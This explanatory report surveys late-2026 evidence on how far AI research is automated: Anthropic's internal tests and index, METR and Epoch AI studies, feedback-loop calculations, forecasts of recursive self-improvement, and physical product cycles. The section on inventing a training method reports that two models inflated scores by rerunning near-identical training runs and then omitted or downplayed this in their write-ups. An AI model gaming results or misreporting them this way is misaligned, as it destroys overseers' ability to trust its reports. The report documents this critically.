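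### Experiments with a fixed goal

Some of Anthropic's tests are objective. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

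The test is useful mainly for comparing models with each other and with people, since all of them start from the same program. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient that program is. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains frontier models, so a 52-fold speedup on the test does not mean that AI can make real training runs 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain on one piece of Google's training code is a better guide to how much AI can improve such code.

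In April 2026 Anthropic went further and let a group of agents design their own experiments. The agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. Their results were scored on a scale from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and the strong one can reach 80 percent. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, which in this example would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent. The agents closed 97 percent, which would bring it to 79.4 percent. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working 40 hours each would have had a tenth of that time, but the extra hours are a real advantage of agents because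 a company can easily run many at once.

A more serious limit is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where Anthropic would need it. People also chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents showed they could search very effectively for a high score on a small problem, but a method that works only there adds little to the next frontier model.

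### Research taste as a measured gap

Anthropic's staff still do better than Claude at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. To try to measure this gap in research taste, the company found 129 moments in work sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

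Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the models probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

It is easier to beat a researcher's decision when that decision was a mistake, so Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were mistakes, a model that won 64 percent of the time on those and 20 percent of the time on the rest would have the better suggestion 29 percent of the time overall. It would win more often than it lost only if more than two-thirds of the decisions were mistakes.

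This calculation assumes that the AI judge is reliable and that other decisions resemble the ones Anthropic picked. Still, it suggests that letting the model make every decision would have made the research worse. The model could be a useful adviser, though, if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are better.

People disagree about how much this gap matters. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI are years apart and that most progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher could direct far more work.

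Gundlach and colleagues found that two ideas accounted for most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency they could explain. If progress depends that much on rare ideas, faster routine work will help mainly by letting researchers test more ideas. But much recent progress has come from better training data, which takes a great deal of routine work. AI can therefore speed up an important part of research before it can judge well which ideas to pursue, but it would be risky to assume that the rest of research is unimportant.

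### An index of the whole job

Anthropic designed its automation index to measure how much of a developer's total work AI does, which tests of single tasks don't measure. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude chose the level of automation.

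Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work, including the part Claude led, was at level 3 or above on Epoch AI's scale. About two-thirds was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

The jump from 1 to 26 percent may make the change look more sudden than it was. If AI's share of a typical task rose from 45 percent in February to 55 percent in August, and a task counted as AI-led once AI did more than half of it, nearly every task would become AI-led in six months. Yet AI's contribution would have grown by only ten percentage points. AI's average contribution across all tasks would show the trend more clearly than the share of tasks above a single threshold.

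### What OpenAI reports

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet it. The intern would carry out a supervisor's project, while the full researcher would run its own.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute goes into research. OpenAI has since provided some evidence, reporting that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally rose a hundredfold. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, 90 percent of the compute would still go to other uses. The increase shows that researchers find these models worth running, but it doesn't measure how much the models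 achieve.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI left this example out of the 81-page document describing the model's abilities and risks. Without details of what people did and how long the job would otherwise have taken, outsiders cannot judge how much of the work Sol did.

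### Whole projects without human help

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could carry out a research project on its own. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent that had not seen the paper or its findings. The original authors then graded the agent's work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

One agent had to find out how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other had to design a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for running the model, separate credit for experiments and full internet access.

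Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. One of three AI-written papers from Sakana AI had already scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS sent a set of submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. The original authors were much harder to fool because they had spent months on the same questions.

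The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so the agents did better here than most of them had predicted.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. They began with ideas much like the authors' own but gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that none would work. Neither agent used even half its budget for running the model.

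Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments. The reviewers listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. This is direct evidence that the agents lack research taste, since a good researcher would have known which criticism was fatal.

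Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same problems. They concede that frontier developers may not need this kind of open-ended research for much of their progress.

### Inventing a training method

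Developers more often want a better training method than a publishable paper. In work for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could match a training method that humans had recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper on SDPO. Each had to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI measured their success as a percentage of the improvement that SDPO achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, a new method scoring 51.5 would achieve 15 percent.

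GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains made outside the rules. Even that small gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their working notes show that they knew this was misleading, and Fable 5 wrote that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in their agents, which dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the models, or from giving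 an agent a single number to raise.

Newer models did better but still fell short. The SDPO paper was probably in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and the model scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments failed. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

This suggests that coming up with the idea is not the only obstacle. It also qualifies the finding that agents can do all the engineering. Getting an experiment to run is much easier than getting a delicate training method to work well. To get the method working well, someone has to work out whether a bad result comes from a bug, a poor setting or a bad idea.

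Other tests from late 2026 had similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* tested five models on a benchmark of 25 machine learning research problems. They had 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 percent of the available points. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by one Epoch AI researcher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November retest of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of which met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. These models can do a good deal of a research organisation's work, but people still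 have to finish it.

### Can people judge their own speed-up?

The best-known evidence against relying on self-estimates is a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

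The slowdown itself is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than the models of late 2026. They also knew their own code so well that AI had less to add. The error in their estimates still matters. A developer who thinks AI cut a ten-hour task to eight hours, when it really took 11.9, has overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they did, since their work and tools were very different from the developers'.

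In February 2026 METR reported new data on how AI affects developers' speed, from a larger trial that began in August 2025. Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among newly recruited developers, tasks took about 4 percent less time, with a margin of error from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

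By then, between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial likely understated the benefit. It also gets harder to recruit people willing to work without AI as AI becomes more useful. METR therefore treated the results as weak evidence and began changing the design.

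### METR's study inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by the Canadian nonprofit Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

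METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. These findings are consistent with Anthropic's index, where nothing had reached level 5, and with the failures in the independent tests.

The three main estimates of the effect at Anthropic differ a great deal:

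| What increased | By how much | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 times | 2024 | Count of lines, second quarter of 2026 |
| Work completed on similar projects | About 4 times | Having no AI | Median guess of 130 staff, March 2026 |
| Pace of model improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's estimate, autumn 2026 |

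The comparison is rough, partly because AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline period. But it makes sense that the numbers shrink down the table, because much of the additional code is not very important, and even useful work may have to wait for chips or for someone to review it. Anthropic had already found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The last row, which shows the smallest gain, is the most relevant to how fast AI will advance.

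METR's estimate also has weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, but METR saw the private data and had no product to sell.

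### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

The biggest difference is whether a person stays involved. When Claude leads a project at Anthropic, someone still sets the task, watches the work and approves the result. That person can stop an agent from abandoning a good idea after five hours, or notice that it has misread a chance result. The agents in the independent tests had no such help with their research. A company can therefore hand most of the labour to AI and still depend on people for a few crucial decisions.

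Fixed goals also help AI, but Epoch AI's agents made little progress even with a clear score to improve. Anthropic's training-code test was easier because its starting program left a lot of room for improvement and an agent could time each new version before trying another. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong method and had to train a model to test each idea, so they could make far fewer attempts. AI has the clearest advantage when it can make many quick attempts at a problem that people have not already worked on heavily.

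Most of the developers' other figures depend on judgments by staff or by AI, and either can introduce a consistent error. Suppose Claude led 18 percent of Anthropic's work, but the AI judge wrongly rated one in ten of the remaining tasks as led by Claude. The index would then show 26 percent. A judge from the same model family as the worker may also miss the same errors, such as a subtle flaw that Claude overlooked while writing code.

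AI judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used were mostly right to reject the agents' drafts, but both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether AI can recognise good research requires a mixture of good and bad papers.

Developers also choose which experiments to publish, and they have reasons to impress customers and investors. Their figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic discloses many of the weaknesses itself. Independent tests can understate current abilities because they take months to design and grade, so they tend to cover models that developers have already replaced. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, but newer models were available by the time most people read the results. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those available a year earlier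 would have.

The evidence is fairly clear that, as of late 2026, AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments at leading developers, usually under human direction, but that it cannot yet reliably turn an open research question into a result that experts accept. The evidence is much weaker on how quickly AI is improving at the latter, because there are few repeated tests of whole research projects.

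### What would settle how much is automated

"How much AI research is automated?" can mean how much slower research would be without AI, or how much of it AI could do without people. These questions need different tests because a company could depend completely on AI for its research even if AI could do very little of that research alone.

A randomised trial inside a frontier developer would answer the first question best. Staff would list their projects in advance, and the company would randomly assign each one to a team with the newest model or one with a year-old model. Few people would agree to work without any AI, but most would probably accept an older model for a while. Because staff could not withdraw a project after learning its assignment, the trial would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second study. The trial would measure how long each team took to produce an improvement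 that still works in large models.

Such a trial could be small if the effect is large. Suppose the length of similar projects typically varies by a factor of three around the average. About 40 projects in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of speed. Detecting a 20 percent gain would take about 570 in each group, which is probably more than any developer could manage. The trial would also not measure effects on the whole company, such as a growing queue for chips when every team works faster.

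Answering the second question requires many more tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues. Developers have plenty of suitable projects, because much of their research is never published. They could give agents the starting points of 50 recent internal projects and the same time and chips the human teams had. Experts would then grade the human and AI results without knowing which was which, and the organisers would publish every failure. Repeating this every six months with new projects would show whether agents were catching up.

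Outside experts could also check Anthropic's index at modest cost by rating a random sample of 400 tasks themselves. If they found that AI led 26 percent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. They should weight the tasks by the time people used to spend on them, since automating a thousand five-minute jobs matters less than automating one month-long project. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

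Evaluators who see a developer's private evidence may still disagree with the developer about what it shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations had seen much of the same private evidence. Unless a developer and its evaluators agree before each test on what result would count as automation, they could argue about the same data indefinitely.

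## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, but AI companies were also adding staff and chips during that time. People disagree about what would happen if companies stopped adding them. Some expect each improvement in AI to bring enough new research to make the next one come sooner, while others expect the gains to shrink until progress slows.

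The most direct estimate comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who divide the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The return to research compares gains in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort, and plays the same role as r in the case for rapid acceleration. If it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Research effort combines the work of people and AI agents with the experiments they run. Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

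### The calculation

Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1.

They estimate the link from efficiency to capability by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. This link has a value of 6.5 in the formula, because 6.5 × ln 2 is about 4.5.

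The remaining link then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. This is because, when the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Each doubling also makes models 4.5 points better, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort just to keep the pace steady.

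The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. That is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop strength 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

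A loop of this strength can still speed up progress a great deal. Each gain leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on, adding up to about 2.3 times the original gain. If staff and chips kept growing at a steady rate, AI's help would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast, and it would stay at that speed. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow down. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

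### How easily the answer changes

Changing one input at a time moves the result a long way:

| Assumption changed | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff overestimate their gain, which is really 2.7-fold | 0.40 |
| The fourfold gain applies to only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Efficiency gains add half as many ECI points | 0.28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
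| Most of the fourfold gain came from the last six ECI points | 1.06 |

The estimated return to research may well be too low. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Epoch AI's newer estimate for all improvements together is tenfold. If effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the loop would pass the threshold. But effort has probably grown faster too, as OpenAI's rapidly growing use of coding models suggests. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the return would be back at 1.

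The fourfold gain is more likely to be too high than too low. It is a staff guess about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8. More importantly, it measures what people get done, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their money sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much research depends on it. Making people four times as productive would then raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, this correction leaves the loop at about 0.4.

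But an average over 16 points doesn't show a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The gain over those six points would be 16 percent a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also suggest a way to estimate this link without asking staff. Older studies imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For that to raise total research effort by 15 percent, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company has published this share, but it is probably much lower, which supports the conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold. The loop would get stronger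 as companies moved money from salaries and experiments to agents.

The link from efficiency to capability is the best measured of the three, but the estimate may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithms helped mainly at larger scale. If new ones do too, they will add fewer points when compute stops growing. Comparisons between models can also exaggerate the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms.

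The feedback loop is probably too weak to accelerate by itself, because the corrections to the staff estimate are large and well founded. The calculation is too rough to show how far below the threshold the loop is.

### Why a loop can spurt and then stall

A loop strength that is above 1 at one moment can later fall below 1. In the earlier example of two training procedures that each use half the compute, AI can improve only one. At first, a 1 percent gain in that procedure cuts the total compute by half a percent. Once the procedure is ten times as efficient, it uses only 9 percent of the remaining compute, so another 1 percent gain saves 0.09 percent. A loop that started with a strength of 2 would have fallen to about 0.4, even though the AI was still as good at research as it was at the start.

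METR saw something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 per 1 percent gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are better evidence that progress slows than of exactly where it slows.

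Acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities narrow if they help improve algorithms and broad if they help produce goods and services. The feedback loop depends only on narrow abilities. If successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency took 12, 6 and 3 months but added 4, 2 and 1 points to a measure of broad ability, algorithms would improve faster and faster while broad ability kept rising at four points a year.

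The resulting AI might solve old problems in mathematics while making little progress in fields where results are harder to check. That gap might close if an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything.

Another limit appears when the number of researchers grows very quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. Trammell (2026) makes a related objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of ideas, and no number of engineers could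 double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one change before designing the next.

How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on tools such as simulators and software for coordinating agents. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
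- If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Historical estimates of the return to research cannot show which effect would be larger, because they come from years when the number of researchers tripled, whereas automation could multiply it by thousands.

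### Loops through revenue and chips

The calculation so far leaves out the money that better AI earns, which a company can spend on chips and data to improve its models further. In the full version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the strengths of these economic loops are added to that of the software loop. If software contributes 0.56, the economic loops need to contribute only 0.44 to bring the total to 1.

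*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory. Research in one sector, such as software, raises productivity in others, such as chip design, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Software and chip research can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. In either sector alone, a 1 percent improvement would speed up research by only 0.7 percent, so progress would slow down. If both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so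 progress in both accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The six years are counted from the full automation of software research, which no company has reached. As in the r model, infinite growth means very fast growth until some outside limit intervenes.

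Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because factories take years to build.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

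Nobody has estimated the strength of these economic loops. Investors supply much of the money that AI companies spend, so budgets depend on expectations as well as sales. Local opposition can interrupt these loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### How delay sets the pace

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The number depends on how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how much of that benefit survives testing and deployment, and how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small extra gain in AI's research ability grows from one development cycle to the next, but even in a strong loop each cycle takes time.

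More staff and chips speed up this growth only to a point. At most, the extra gain multiplies by the reproduction number once per cycle. Over a year, that gives the following limits:

| Reproduction number | 12-month cycle | 6-month cycle | 3-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

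A weak loop with a short cycle can outpace a stronger one with a long cycle. Davidson and Houlden expect developers to shorten training runs as efficiency improves, but the cycle also includes testing the model, checking its safety and putting it to use in research. To go much faster, a developer would have to shorten those steps too.

The start of self-sustaining acceleration might be hard to notice. In the top row of the table, with a reproduction number of 1.1 and a yearly cycle, an extra gain grows by at most 10 percent a year, which nobody could distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in spending and luck. Neither a steady trend nor fast progress proves which side of the threshold the loop is on.

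Burtsev compares several scenarios with a half-year cycle. Without any feedback, AI in the model reaches human-level ability after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Feedback that never crosses the threshold still brings human-level ability forward by about 3 years and superintelligence by about 22. The strongest feedback cuts the gap between the two from 72 years to less than six months, after which progress slows because the model has a built-in ceiling. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Feedback changes the later stage far more than the earlier one, so two forecasters could agree on when AI will match people and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will follow.

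The feedback loop can also run across companies. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, each developer alone is below the threshold, but they learn enough from each other to put the group above it. Measuring the loop inside one company could miss this.

### What developers report

Google DeepMind's evidence points to a weak feedback loop. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, concluded in October that AI R&D was not accelerating significantly from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

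Less than two months later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop ran without people.

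The two statements can both be true. If ideas get harder to find, even steady progress requires more research effort every year. AI may have supplied much of that extra effort, which would make it a major factor in progress even though progress was no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth rather than successive generations.

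The evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at the company that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR says it is significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the loop will keep getting stronger, which is the point in dispute. The contrast with Google could reflect a real difference between the companies, or only differences in what was measured and when.

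### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. These forecasts predate the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

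In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes telling such a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do the rest. Clark also expects progress to speed up further, but his forecast is about automation, and it could come true with a loop strength below 1.

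Surveys of experts give much later dates for AI that can match people across a wide range of work. Burtsev cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50 percent chance of such AI by 2047. A later panel of 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with 25 and 75 percent dates of 2039 and 2065. The two surveys defined the goal differently, and the first predates coding agents such as Claude Code.

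These dates are compatible with Clark's forecast, because AI could learn to build its own successor well before it can do most other work. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones.

### What would settle it

Companies already hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI made a start in November 2026 with *Research acceleration*, which covers the company's use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, how its researchers spend their time, and its own version of the ECI.

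A randomised trial of newer against older models, like the one proposed for measuring today's speed-up, could also measure how much a more capable model increases research effort. If the two models were 4.5 ECI points apart and the return to research were 1, teams with the newer model would have to produce twice as much research as teams with the older one for the loop to reach the threshold. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the effect was growing.

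Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether compute will hold research back by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 10, 20 and 90 percent, doubling both would help far more than the separate gains suggest, so extra AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. The answers would be opinions, but a company could check them by changing the budgets of a few teams.

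Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and the same amount of time to work on it. If 1,000 agents achieved little more in a week than 100 did, coordination would already be a bottleneck. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that bottleneck eases. The time limit has to stay fixed because otherwise it would be unclear whether progress slowed because agents got in each other's way or because the problem got harder.

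## How fast machines can improve chips, medicines and other products

A computer can build and test a new version of a program within hours. For chips, medicines and robots, someone has to manufacture each version and test it in the physical world. The time this takes determines how soon better AI leads to better products, including the chips that AI runs on.

### From proposal to working product

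Designers repeatedly propose a version of a product, simulate it on a computer, build it, test it and learn what to change. AI can already help with proposing, simulating and learning. Building and testing depend mostly on machines, materials and living things, and by Amdahl's law these slower stages limit how much the whole cycle can speed up.

Good simulation lets designers skip some of the building and testing. Chip designers can simulate a circuit accurately enough to find most errors before they manufacture anything. Biology is much harder to predict. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean more useful proteins.

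The length of a round varies widely between products. For custom AI chips, Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months as fast for getting from concept to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to be manufactured. For robots, the slow part is building the factory. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that this takes 6 to 12 months in China and at least two years in most Western countries.

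| Product | Typical time for one round | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Code around an AI model | About 2 hours (AIDE²) | Testing each rewrite |
| Small protein | A few weeks | Making the protein and measuring whether it binds |
| Frontier AI model | Months | The training run |
| New material | Hours or days for a sample, often years for a product | Heating the ingredients, then testing durability |
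| Robot from a new factory | 6 to 12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Building the factory |
| AI chip | 18 to 24 months to tape-out, then months of manufacturing | Detailed design and checking |
| Medicine | 10 to 15 years | Trials in people |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, a company can build a robot prototype much faster than it can build a factory, but it can't supply large numbers of customers until the factory is running.

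### A drug programme with instant design

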